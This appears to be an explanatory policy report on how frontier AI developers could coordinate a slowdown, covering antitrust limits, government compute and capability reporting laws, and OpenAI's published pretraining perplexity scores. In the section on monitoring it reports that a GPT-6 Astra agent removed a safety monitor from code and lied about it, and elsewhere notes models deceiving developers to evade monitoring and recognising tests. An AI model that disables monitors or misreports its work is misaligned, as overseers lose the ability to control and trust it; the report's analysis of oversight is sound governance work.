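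Critics of a broad exemption argue that it could protect the leading companies from competition. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Whether or not it improved safety, a slowdown would let today's leaders keep selling their existing models with less fear of being overtaken. That doesn't prove bad faith, but a regulator couldn't easily tell a sincere slowdown from a self-serving one by how fast the companies release products.

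### Designs that lower the legal risk

Companies can reduce the risk by sharing only what a safety problem requires, keeping that information away from sales and strategy staff, and continuing to make training and release decisions independently. Holland & Knight think a court would view rivals more favorably if they funded safety research together and set their own timetables than if they promised to slow down.

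An intermediary can keep sensitive details from reaching a competitor, and the Forum already does some of this work. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a new standards body, which they hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, compares it to FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. A federal agency oversees FINRA, but the companies plan to run the AI body without government oversight.

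Using a go-between doesn't make an illegal agreement legal. Even if an auditor told each developer only whether the other was within an agreed limit, a court could still find the limit itself illegal.

Combining several companies' figures before releasing them, or aggregation, works poorly when there are so few companies. If an auditor publishes the average amount of compute that A and B use for training, B can double it, subtract its own figure and find A's exactly. With a third company in the average, B learns only the total for the other two, which keeps A's figure private. But if that total is too high, B can't tell which company broke its promise.

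A former US rule on data sharing shows the same difficulty. Until 2023, the competition agencies normally did not challenge surveys of health care prices and wages that met certain conditions, which lawyers in other industries also used as a guide. An independent body had to run the survey, the data had to be more than three months old, and each published figure had to combine data from at least five participants, with none supplying more than a quarter of it. The agencies withdrew the rule because they had come to think it too permissive. Three AI companies could not have met the five-participant minimum, and a three-month wait is already the longest detection lag at which the agreement between A and B could hold with a discount factor of 0.8.

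Government involvement offers stronger protection only if the government has the legal authority to give it, and informal encouragement isn't enough. In 1940 oil companies accused of raising prices told the Supreme Court that federal officials had known about and supported their programme. The Court answered that even tacit approval by officials would not have made the programme immune. AI companies would be in much the same position if they had only a friendly meeting at the White House to rely on.

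A limit imposed by law avoids most of the problem, because A and B would each be obeying the government rather than making a deal with each other. US law generally lets competitors lobby together for such a limit. A and B could also send their training plans to a regulator instead of exchanging them, although B would then depend on the regulator to notice if A's report was false.

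## Compute and capability reports to governments

Several governments have adopted reporting requirements for AI developers. The United States had one from late 2023 until January 2025, the European Union and California have laws in force, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. These requirements determine only what officials learn about a model and how soon, and do not limit how capable it may be.

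### What the laws require

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 called for the most extensive reporting. It directed the Commerce Department to make companies report their current and planned training, their protection of model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour (Federal Register, 2023). The tests covered biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication, among other things. The reporting threshold was 10^26 FLOP of training compute, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

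Owners of computing clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations a second also had to report where the clusters were and how powerful. A cluster at that threshold could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in about 12 days at full theoretical speed, or about a month at a more realistic 40% of full speed. This part of the order therefore covered companies that could start a large run, whether or not they had.

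The department sent companies a mandatory survey in January 2024. That September it proposed a permanent system of quarterly notices (Federal Register, 2024). Each notice would cover the next six months, so a developer filing on 15 April would list every run above the reporting threshold that it planned to conduct before 15 October. The department would then send questions, and the developer would have 30 days to answer.

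The quarterly notices never began. AGORA, a database of AI laws, shows in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) that the rule was still unfinished in November 2024, and President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes Trump's 2026 order as an expansion of voluntary oversight that stops short of licensing. The order, as printed in the Federal Register, lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The consulting firm EY notes that several developers had already signed voluntary access agreements in May. If A took part, officials might not see its March model until August.

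The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The Act's *Article 52* gives the company two weeks to notify the European Commission, counting from when the model meets the condition or the company knows that it will. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so a notice can arrive before training ends. The company may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, for example after an alert from its scientific panel.

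The notice need only show that the model meets the condition. The Commission gets more detail through the Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025 that companies can use to show they comply with the Act. Signatories send a safety framework and, around the time of release, a report on each model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. Meta declined to sign when the Code came out.

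The Act has a gap for internal models such as A's. One of its recitals (the explanatory passages at the front) exempts models used purely for internal processes, provided they aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A could argue that a model writing code for its successor is exempt until A decides to sell it.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of "any assessment" they make of the catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Catastrophic risk means the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime without human oversight, or escapes control. Developers must also report certain safety incidents,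 including cases where a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring and raises the risk of catastrophe.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of this. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, describes the main differences, such as a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents instead of California's 15 days.

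| | US order and proposed rule | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Revoked January 2025; rule never final | In force | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Trigger | 10^26 FLOP (10^23 for mainly biological data), or a very large cluster | 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | 10^26 FLOP; internal-use reports also need revenue above $500 million | Same as California |
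| Content | Current and planned training, security, test results | Proof that the model meets the condition; under the Code, a safety framework and model reports | Summaries of risk from internal use; safety incidents | Same, plus a statement of ownership and contacts |
| Deadline | Each quarter, looking six months ahead | Two weeks | Every three months or another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses; incidents within 15 days | Every three months or a schedule that the state agrees to; incidents within 72 hours |
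| Recipient | Commerce Department | European Commission | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Confidentiality | Secret unless the president decides that secrecy harms national defence | Protection for trade secrets; public list of models | Exempt from public-records law | Exempt, but the office may pass reports to other public bodies |
| Maximum penalty | $10,000 or a year in prison for wilful failure | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

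In both states, developers have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority about an incident that threatens imminent death or serious injury.

### What a report on internal use can leave out

California requires a summary of risk, and a developer can become much more capable without judging that its risk has changed much. Suppose A's March model is much better than its predecessor at designing AI experiments but no better at helping anyone build a weapon, and A's monitoring still works. A's next summary to the state could truthfully describe a small risk and leave out the gain in capability.

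California requires A to summarize any assessment it has made, but A's own safety framework determines when A makes one. The framework must describe how A manages risks from internal use, and A can be fined for ignoring it. If the framework calls for an assessment only before a model's release to the whole staff, a small team could use the model for months before A had to produce a summary.

Both states require a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, but they define deployment as making the model available to a third party. Developer A could therefore use its model internally from March to September without publishing a report.

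New York has more freedom than California to ask for better information. Its new office can write rules and may consider further reporting requirements, so it might be able to ask for capability scores or compute totals without new legislation. Developers in New York also need the office's agreement to report on a schedule other than every three months, whereas California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule.

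Governments differ in their power to check the reports they receive. The Defense Production Act, the law behind Biden's order, allows the president to inspect a company's records and premises and take sworn testimony. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission request documents and evaluate models. California requires its emergency office to review incident reports but does not provide for audits of the summaries.

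California instead relies partly on employees, and its law protects those who report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general or a federal authority. This protection covers only employees responsible for managing the risk of safety incidents, although older whistleblower laws protect others. An engineer on A's training team may know more about the new model than any employee this protection covers.

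The states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but make an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that tests its model carefully but misses a capability therefore has a defence, which reduces the incentive to test less.

The penalties are probably too small to deter a large company that wants to conceal something. California's maximum penalty is $1 million, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest developer covered by its internal-use duty. The EU could fine a company with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million. A company might risk even that fine if it expected a secret lead to win it most of the market, especially if it thought detection was unlikely.

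### What companies have filed

Companies answered the 2024 US survey, but the department didn't publish their answers. In the EU, the duty to notify has applied since August 2025, while the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models began in August 2026. California's law has applied since January 2026. By early October 2026, neither the Commission nor California appeared to have announced a fine for a false or missing report. New York's duties hadn't started by then.

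This silence is weak evidence of good behaviour. California keeps the summaries secret, so an outsider can't tell whether a company has filed on time. From 2027 the state will publish a yearly report with anonymised information about incidents, but the law doesn't require the report to include a count of the internal-use summaries. New York will at least publish a list of the large developers that have filed their ownership statements, though a statement lasts two years and contains no information about models.

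### How to estimate training compute

A developer can estimate the compute for a training run from two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the model multiplies each parameter by a value and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those are counted.

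Take a model with 4 × 10^11 active parameters that trains on 2 × 10^13 tokens:

6 × 4 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This training run is almost five times the EU's compute threshold but less than half the American one, so a company could have to notify the European Commission without having to report anything to California.

The hardware gives a second estimate. A chip that can do 10^15 operations a second and averages 40% of that speed does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so 20,000 chips would need about 69 days for a run of 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP. An official who received the number of parameters and tokens could calculate the run's compute and check it against the company's chip logs. If A claimed a run of that size but had kept those chips busy with training for 200 days, the estimate from the logs would be almost three times the claimed figure, and A would have to explain the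 difference.

The comparison is approximate because chips idle when equipment fails, and a company may abandon one run and start again. It would catch a large understatement more reliably than a small one, much as naval intelligence officers found large excesses in tonnage easier to notice.

### How better algorithms weaken a fixed threshold

A compute threshold doesn't move when training methods improve. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a developer can match the model above two years later with a ninth of the compute:

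4.8 × 10^25 ÷ 3² ≈ 5.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The equally capable model would then fall below the EU's line. It would cross the line after about 17 months.

A tripling each year is close to the best-known estimate. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed in January 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. The spread makes a large difference to how long the threshold remains useful:

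| Assumed improvement | Efficiency gain per year | Compute for equal capability after two years | Time until it falls below 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving every 14 months | 1.8× | 1.5 × 10^25 | 32 months |
| Halving every 8 months | 2.8× | 6.0 × 10^24 | 18 months |
| Tripling every year | 3× | 5.3 × 10^24 | 17 months |
| Amodei's guess | 4× | 3.0 × 10^24 | 14 months |
| Halving every 5 months | 5.3× | 1.7 × 10^24 | 11 months |

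At the slow end, the model is still above the EU's line after two years. At the fast end, it falls below within one.

These figures call for caution. Ho and colleagues used models released up to 2023, before developers relied so heavily on reinforcement learning. In 2025 Gundlach and colleagues at MIT found that much of the measured improvement depended on scale, with small models gaining far less than large ones. A developer working below the threshold may therefore gain less than the average, so the table may exaggerate how quickly small runs catch up.

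In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Omaar (2024) objected to the US proposal's reliance on compute thresholds. Lowering the threshold every year would partly solve the problem. To keep pace with a yearly tripling, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two. But the lower threshold would cover more and more companies, including many far behind the frontier.

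For agreements between frontier developers, the threshold matters less than whether a report reveals progress, because their largest runs will probably stay above the threshold for years. In a compute report, two runs of the same size a year apart would look identical to an official, even if the second produced a much stronger model, so officials would also need a measure of capability.

California's Department of Technology must review the definition of a frontier model every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and consider whether outsiders can verify which developers it covers. The European Commission can designate models using criteria other than compute. Both provisions help governments decide which companies should report.

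### What happens after pretraining

California and New York count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards their 10^26 FLOP thresholds, so a developer can't avoid them by moving compute from pretraining to post-training. The proposed US rule also included these methods in its definition of training, but applied its threshold to each "training run". A company could have argued that ten runs of 5 × 10^25 FLOP on one model were each below the threshold, although they totalled 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

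The formula is less reliable for this work, because in reinforcement learning a model writes many attempts at a problem and then learns from some of them. Suppose a model with 4 × 10^11 active parameters writes 10^13 tokens of attempts and trains on a tenth of them. Writing takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Training takes another 2.4 × 10^24. A company that counts both gets 1.04 × 10^25, just over the EU's threshold, while one that counts only the training gets less than a quarter of that. Regulators need one counting method, because otherwise two honest companies could report very different figures for the same work.

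Once a model has passed the threshold, more post-training doesn't take it past another one. In California and New York, a developer must publish a new transparency report when it deploys a "substantially modified" version, but the developer's own framework explains how it decides which modifications are substantial. Inference-time scaling involves no training, so no training threshold covers it.

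### What the state learns and B does not

Suppose the US proposal had become law and A's run was above 10^26 FLOP. A would have had to report the run on 15 January if it had already planned it, or by 15 April if it decided later. Officials would therefore have known about the model at least five months before it went on sale in September.

With a secret report to the government, B would still have learned of the expansion in September, a detection lag of six months. B's lag is the one that matters because the threat of B's response holds the agreement together.

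The report could still reduce miscoordination. Officials who knew in April that A had a much stronger model could help hospitals and power companies prepare for more sophisticated cyberattacks. They could also ask A about its safeguards before it released the model.

None of these laws makes it an offence to train a stronger model. If a law capped training and the fine exceeded A's expected gain, the state's penalty could replace B's response, and B wouldn't need to know what A was doing. Under these laws, the official who read A's report in April would see a lawful training run and might never have heard of A's promise to B.

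The official may not be on B's side either. One stated purpose of the US proposal was to let the government decide whether it needed to "stimulate development" of powerful models for national defence. A government competing with another country might be pleased to learn that A had broken its promise to slow down.

### Passing on a warning

A government that wanted to help B could give it less revealing information based on A's confidential report. The simplest version is a regular statement that every participating company is within an agreed limit. Under a quarterly system, A's March run would appear in its April report, officials would have until mid-May to receive answers, and they would then withhold the expected statement. B's lag would be two to three months, short enough for the agreement to survive at a discount factor of 0.8 or 0.9.

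If A and B are the only participants, B can work out that A exceeded the limit. With five participants, B would know only that at least one of the other four had exceeded it, and might respond by racing against all of them. The government would then have to name the company or impose a penalty itself.

A warning about capabilities could be more useful for safety. Officials might tell developers and software companies that a model can now find a certain kind of security flaw, without naming the model's owner or explaining the method. B could then update its tests, and software companies could start looking for the flaws. But the warning might also encourage B to race by showing that the capability is achievable, and with so few leading developers, B would probably guess whose model it was.

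An aggregate, such as the total training compute of the leading companies, would protect trade secrets better. But as with an auditor's average, B couldn't tell from the total which company had broken its promise.

The laws allow very little of this. The Defense Production Act prohibits disclosure unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence, so under the old system officials could not have warned B without that decision. California law lets officials send incident reports to other parts of government but does not give them the same power over the internal-use summaries. New York's office can share both, but only with other government bodies.

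The EU's rules come closest to informing a developer's rivals. The Commission must publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. If it added A's model soon after receiving a notice, B would learn that A had trained a large model, perhaps months before its release. But Article 52 sets no deadline for updating the list, and A would have good grounds for asking the Commission to leave out an unannounced product.

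A law designed to support cooperation could let companies register a joint commitment with the regulator, so that the regulator knew which promises to compare with their reports. The law could also authorise the regulator to tell each participant whether the others were keeping the commitment. Competition law would still apply to the commitment unless the same legislation dealt with that too.

### Leaks, burden and capture

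The Commerce Department called the information it wanted "extremely sensitive". A single database of every leading developer's plans would attract foreign spies, and an official who had read one developer's plans could later take a job at a competitor.

The danger depends on what the database contains. The total compute of a planned run would be somewhat useful to B commercially but wouldn't help anyone copy the model. A description of how A protects its weights could help someone steal them, and detailed tests of a dangerous capability could help someone misuse it. A regulator could reduce the risk by collecting short summaries and inspecting the details at the company's offices. California and New York partly follow this approach by collecting summaries and restricting who may read them.

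New York's restriction may have a drafting error. The law exempts internal-use reports made under section 1421 from public-records requests, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. A court might well apply the exemption to these reports anyway, as the legislature evidently intended, but a developer worried about leaks would prefer not to depend on that.

The reporting burden is a weaker objection for companies of this size. The department estimated that its proposal would take new respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year and that at most 15 companies were over the thresholds. That is about 333 hours each for 15 companies, or roughly two months' work for one person, and 1,000 hours each if there were only five. The estimate may be too low, since agencies have little reason to exaggerate the burden of their own rules, but even ten times as much work would be a minor expense for a developer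 that can afford a frontier training run.

Overlapping laws add some needless work. A serious incident could require separate reports to California, New York and the EU, with different deadlines. Officials in both states may accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident rule, which would remove part of this duplication, but no mandatory federal rule of that kind replaced Biden's order.

One worry about capture by incumbents is that they may welcome rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. The $500 million revenue threshold exempts small American developers from most of the state duties. The EU's notification rule has no such exemption, so a start-up that rented enough chips for the 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP run would have to notify the Commission. Notification alone costs little, but the evaluations and risk management that come with "systemic risk" status cost more.

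Large companies may also persuade lawmakers to weaken the rules. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists amendments to SB 53 that reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and replaced public disclosure of internal-use assessments with confidential summaries. The analysis doesn't establish that companies caused these changes, and there are legitimate reasons for secrecy. But the amendments removed the provision from which one developer would have learned the most about another's internal models.

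Confidential reporting makes this kind of influence hard to notice, because outsiders can't see whether officials ask difficult questions or accept whatever they receive. A regulator could publish how many reports each company filed, how many were late and how often officials demanded corrections, without revealing anything about the models. New York's public list of developers is a first step toward this kind of disclosure.

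## OpenAI's publication of its pretraining scores

On 22 November 2026, in a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI published the pretraining scores of its models since GPT-3.5 and of an internal model it had not released. No law or agreement required it to. The post informed rival developers directly, whereas under the reporting laws officials may learn about a new model months before rivals do. Pachocki wants other developers to publish comparable scores and to agree on a limit that none of them will cross until they can monitor AI better.

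### How log-perplexity works

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. To calculate log-perplexity, engineers take text the model hasn't trained on and look up the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. They then take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

Suppose a model gave the correct next token probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80% at three successive positions. The negative natural logarithms of these are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average, 0.77, is the log-perplexity. Perplexity is e^0.77, or about 2.15, which is equivalent to choosing between 2.15 equally likely tokens each time. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0.

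Small differences in the score add up over a long text. A model with a score of 0.76 gives a 100-token passage a probability about three million times higher (e^15) than a model with a score of 0.91. Pachocki describes pretraining as building a compressor, because a program that predicts text well can also store it in less space. At a score of 0.91, 1,000 tokens take up about 1,310 bits, compared with about 1,100 at 0.76.

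### The published scores

OpenAI measured its models on a fixed sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training data. Pachocki chose this test because OpenAI relies on it most to judge progress in pretraining. The perplexities and probabilities in this table follow from his scores:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
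|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Unnamed model | About 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematics problems |
| Future models | 0.70 to 0.68 | 2.01 to 1.97 | 50% to 51% | New capabilities that he can't yet name |

The unreleased model scores better than GPT-6.2 Astra, the most advanced released model on the chart, but the post's text doesn't give the unreleased model's score or identify the model at 0.76. Readers of the text therefore can't tell how close OpenAI already is to the range where Pachocki expects the next big change.

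Pachocki extrapolated the range of 0.68 to 0.70 from recent progress, and it has no special mathematical significance. He admits that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score. An ability can appear suddenly even though the score improves smoothly. If a task takes 50 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, it finishes the whole task 8% of the time. At 99% per step, which lowers the average loss on each step by only 0.04, it finishes 61% of the time.

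### How much faster pretraining has improved

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the scores of OpenAI's released models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A developer with a log-perplexity of 0.76 would reach 0.70 in about five months at the faster rate, or 2.7 years at the slower one. Reaching 0.68 would take about six months or 3.6 years. The time left to agree on a limit therefore depends heavily on whether the acceleration is real and continues.

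The slower rate is an average over a very uneven period. GPT-4 scored 0.08 better than GPT-3.5, almost as much as the fitted line falls in four years, and then scores hardly moved until late 2025. The recent fall is therefore partly a return to progress after a plateau.

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph comes from the way OpenAI took the measurements. thezvi doubts this but thinks it possible, and adds that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. Chance alone probably didn't cause the acceleration, because OpenAI tested every model on the same sample, and an unusually easy or hard sample would shift all the scores similarly. A small sample of one company's code may still be a poor guide to progress in general.

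A change of tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, could also have distorted the graph. OpenAI switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new one split the same code into, say, 10% fewer tokens, each token would contain more to predict, and a model as good as GPT-4 would score 1.01 instead of 0.91. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the plateau hides some progress and the acceleration looks sharper than it was. That switch can't explain the fall during 2026, though a later one could.

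OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to AI's own contribution. Raschka would like to see the same scores plotted against training compute, which would help show how much of the gain came from larger runs and how much from better methods. Rivals would also learn a lot more from such a plot.

### A limit tied to better monitoring

Developers rely heavily on chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other AI models read a model's written reasoning to look for misbehaviour. Pachocki expects today's methods of checking a model's behaviour to become less reliable as pretraining improves, partly because models will recognise tests more often. Monitoring already has problems. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed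 a safety monitor from some code and lied about it.

He therefore proposes that developers agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and on what they must achieve before exceeding it, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Once they had achieved that, they would agree on the next limit. He also wants shared rules for testing the models he expects at 0.68 to 0.70, and for challenging the evidence that they are safe. These rules would have to be in place by the time anyone first used the models, even internally, so A could not have used its March model before meeting them.

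Pachocki hasn't proposed a number or a date for the first limit, as the business news site PYMNTS points out. Developers might want to stop well before the score reaches 0.70.

A limit on log-perplexity has a practical advantage over one based on dangerous capabilities. Engineers can measure the score throughout pretraining, and they can usually estimate a large run's final score from smaller runs. A developer would therefore know it was about to exceed the limit even if it had no idea what the finished model could do.

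The milestone is harder to define. A new monitoring method might work well on current models but fail on the next ones, and a company that wanted to resume training would have a reason to judge it generously. Unless the companies agree beforehand on how to test the method and who will run the test, they will probably disagree about whether they have reached the milestone.

### Microsoft's score

Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft soon published a score of 0.819 for his company's MAI-2 Base, close to that of the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Reports seem to conflict on whether he considers the two scores comparable. According to PYMNTS, he says different companies' scores are not directly comparable. But in the statement thezvi quotes, he says Microsoft used OpenAI's test data with its permission and the two models use the same tokenizer, so "the numbers are directly comparable".

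The reports are compatible. Suleyman calls Microsoft's access to the test data a special case and expects comparisons with other companies to need different data and a different unit. His figure is therefore comparable with OpenAI's, but a score from Google might not be.

Microsoft had already compared the models privately. 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider story, reports that Suleyman told staff in October that MAI-Base-2 was better than the model behind GPT-5.6 and that Microsoft had trained it with a quarter of the compute. In November he claimed only that the two were "in the same ballpark".

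If the compute claim is right, Microsoft reached about the same score as OpenAI with a much smaller training run. But the claim is one executive's account of his own product, and nobody outside the two companies appears to have checked it.

### Comparing other companies' models

Suleyman suggests using bits per byte, which measures how many bits a model needs to store each byte of the original text. To calculate it, engineers multiply the log-perplexity by the number of tokens, divide by 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) to convert to bits, and divide by the number of bytes.

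Suppose A and B test their models on the same 4,000-byte file:

| | Tokens in the file | Log-perplexity | Total bits | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.80 | 1,154 | 0.29 |
| B | 1,250 | 0.68 | 1,226 | 0.31 |

A's model is the better predictor because it encodes the whole file in fewer bits. B's log-perplexity is far better, and would put its model in the range that worries Pachocki, only because B's tokenizer cuts the code into shorter pieces that are easier to predict. If a limit used log-perplexity, a company could stay within it by choosing a tokenizer with longer tokens, which would not work if the limit used bits per byte.

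The companies would still have to agree on which text to test their models on. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia et al., 2023) criticised the common practice of giving one score for a large mixture of text, since the mixture contains many kinds of language. It tests models on 546 separate domains instead. OpenAI's test has the opposite problem, because it covers only code. A developer that specialised in biology might score well below OpenAI on it and still have a more dangerous model.

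Pachocki concedes that code is a poor guide to the abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what OpenAI trained them on. A company can also change its score by changing how much code it trains on, without making its model much better or worse at other work. A shared limit would therefore need to cover several kinds of text, perhaps with a separate line for each, so that averaging couldn't hide a strong result in one area.

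The test may be easier for OpenAI's models than for other companies' models if OpenAI's were trained on the rest of its code, which probably has a similar style. Microsoft's result suggests that any advantage is small, but Microsoft is unusually close to OpenAI.

Scores can be useful for some purposes even if they aren't comparable across companies. thezvi argues that the most useful information at first is how quickly each company's own models are improving. If Google published a series of scores on its own test, outsiders could see whether its pretraining had sped up in 2026 as OpenAI's did. But they couldn't use those scores to tell whether Google had exceeded a limit that OpenAI had agreed to.

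### What a company could still do below the limit

The most serious weakness of a perplexity limit is how much progress it would permit. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go below GPT-4's perplexity, the agreement would have allowed most of OpenAI's progress up to GPT-5.2, because that progress came from post-training and step-by-step reasoning.

Raschka's account of how models learn partly supports a limit on pretraining. In his view, pretraining gives a model its knowledge, post-training lets it draw on that knowledge, and the software around the model helps it apply what it knows. A limit on pretraining might therefore slow progress once developers had got most of what they could out of the existing base model. Experience since GPT-4 suggests that this can take years.

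Developers would also have to agree on where pretraining ends. Pachocki acknowledges that new methods can blur the stages of training. A company could stop its official pretraining just short of the limit and teach the model more during post-training. Testing the finished model wouldn't reliably reveal this, because post-training can make a model worse at predicting ordinary text while making it better at useful tasks. This is probably why Pachocki wants the limit to include other measurements, though he doesn't specify them.

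Another difficulty with successive limits is that nobody knows the lowest log-perplexity a model could reach. It is above 0, because even a perfect model couldn't predict everything programmers write. A model that goes from 0.76 to 0.70 has removed 23% of its avoidable error if the lowest possible score is 0.50, but 55% if it is 0.65.

The difference matters because training follows approximate scaling laws, under which each further cut in avoidable error multiplies the compute required. If avoidable error shrinks in proportion to compute^0.1 (an invented but plausible exponent), getting from 0.76 to 0.70 takes 14 times as much compute in the first case and about 2,700 times as much in the second. Evenly spaced limits, such as 0.75, 0.70 and 0.65, could therefore permit increasingly large advances. Pachocki likewise warns that smaller gains in the score will mean larger leaps in intelligence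 as models approach the lowest possible value.

### Who could check the scores

Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have confirmed its scores. Microsoft is in the best position to try, since it has the test data and a licence to OpenAI's models, but Suleyman didn't say in his statement that Microsoft has verified the published series.

The test itself would need little computing power. Microsoft's model has 80 billion active parameters, so at two operations per parameter for each token, a test of ten million tokens would take 1.6 × 10^18 operations. The chip in the earlier compute example could do that in a little over an hour. An auditor could run the test on the company's own computers without taking the model away.

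But the auditor would have to keep the text secret, because a company that had it could train on it and get an excellent score. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's test data carries this risk, although there is no sign that Microsoft misused it. An auditor could avoid the problem by collecting new text after all the developers had finished training, then testing all the models on it.

A harder problem is making sure that the company presents its best model. If A gave the auditor its January model and hid its March one, the score would be accurate but useless to B. The auditor would also need records of A's training runs and chips, or enough access to the company to notice another model.

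Pachocki's proposal also doesn't specify how soon a company would have to publish. OpenAI's chart plots most models at their release dates, so it doesn't show how long the company had used them beforehand. The unreleased model is an exception, but OpenAI chose when to reveal it. If A had to publish the score of its best base model every month, even if it didn't plan to sell the model, B would learn of an expansion within about a month. That would be soon enough for the agreement to survive at either discount factor, as long as A told the truth and lost most of its advantage once B found out.

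The post mentions no penalty for a false score or for crossing a limit. A listed company such as Microsoft might face claims from investors if it published a false figure that affected its share price. This risk is probably a modest deterrent for a developer trying to win a race.

### Why other developers might stay silent

Publishing the scores gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, and thezvi reports that a METR employee confirmed this was a real downside. Competitors can now see how quickly OpenAI's base models are improving and that much lower scores than GPT-4's are achievable, which might encourage some of them to race. But they can't learn anything about its training data or model design from the scores, which are therefore much less useful to them than the research that OpenAI is ceasing to share with Microsoft.

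Publishing the scores also let OpenAI propose a measure, test and unit that suit it because it already uses them. Its chart shows rapid progress, which may impress customers and investors. These benefits don't make its safety argument insincere, but a company with disappointing scores would have found that argument harder to make.

The decision was easy for Microsoft because it already had the test data and the right tokenizer, and its new model did well. Suleyman promised to keep sharing pretraining progress on a common test, but his statement of support doesn't commit Microsoft to stop at any particular score.

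B can't tell whether another developer is silent because its models are weak or because they are so strong that it doesn't want to alarm the government or provoke its rivals. The developers with the most important information may have the least reason to publish it. They may not face the pressure that exists in many other markets, where companies with good products publish their results. Customers in those markets assume that a silent company has something to hide, so even average companies have a reason to publish.

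By late November, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI did not appear to have published comparable figures. Hindustan Times found none from other developers just after OpenAI's post, before Microsoft's figure was widely known. Around 24 November, The Vanguard USA noted that neither the post nor TechCrunch's report described any other developer as agreeing to the proposal. Google DeepMind researchers objected, in PYMNTS's summary, that a low score doesn't prove accuracy. They are right that a model can predict a common mistake as well as a correct statement, but Pachocki proposes the score as a warning of new capabilities, and an inaccurate model can still be dangerous.

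METR's staff were more positive. In comments that thezvi quotes, Ajeya Cotra called perplexity a natural measure to track and to base limits on, and hoped other companies would publish their scores. A colleague writing in a personal capacity was less sure that perplexity was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than compute alone.

Anthropic has a legal reason to wait. It recently sold shares to the public, and thezvi notes that it is in a quiet period until 14 December. During this period, US securities law restricts what a company can say, so that investors get reliable information. If Anthropic published an important score now, investors could also ask why the score wasn't in the share sale documents and perhaps sue over the omission. These rules may therefore be delaying information that rivals need in order to cooperate.

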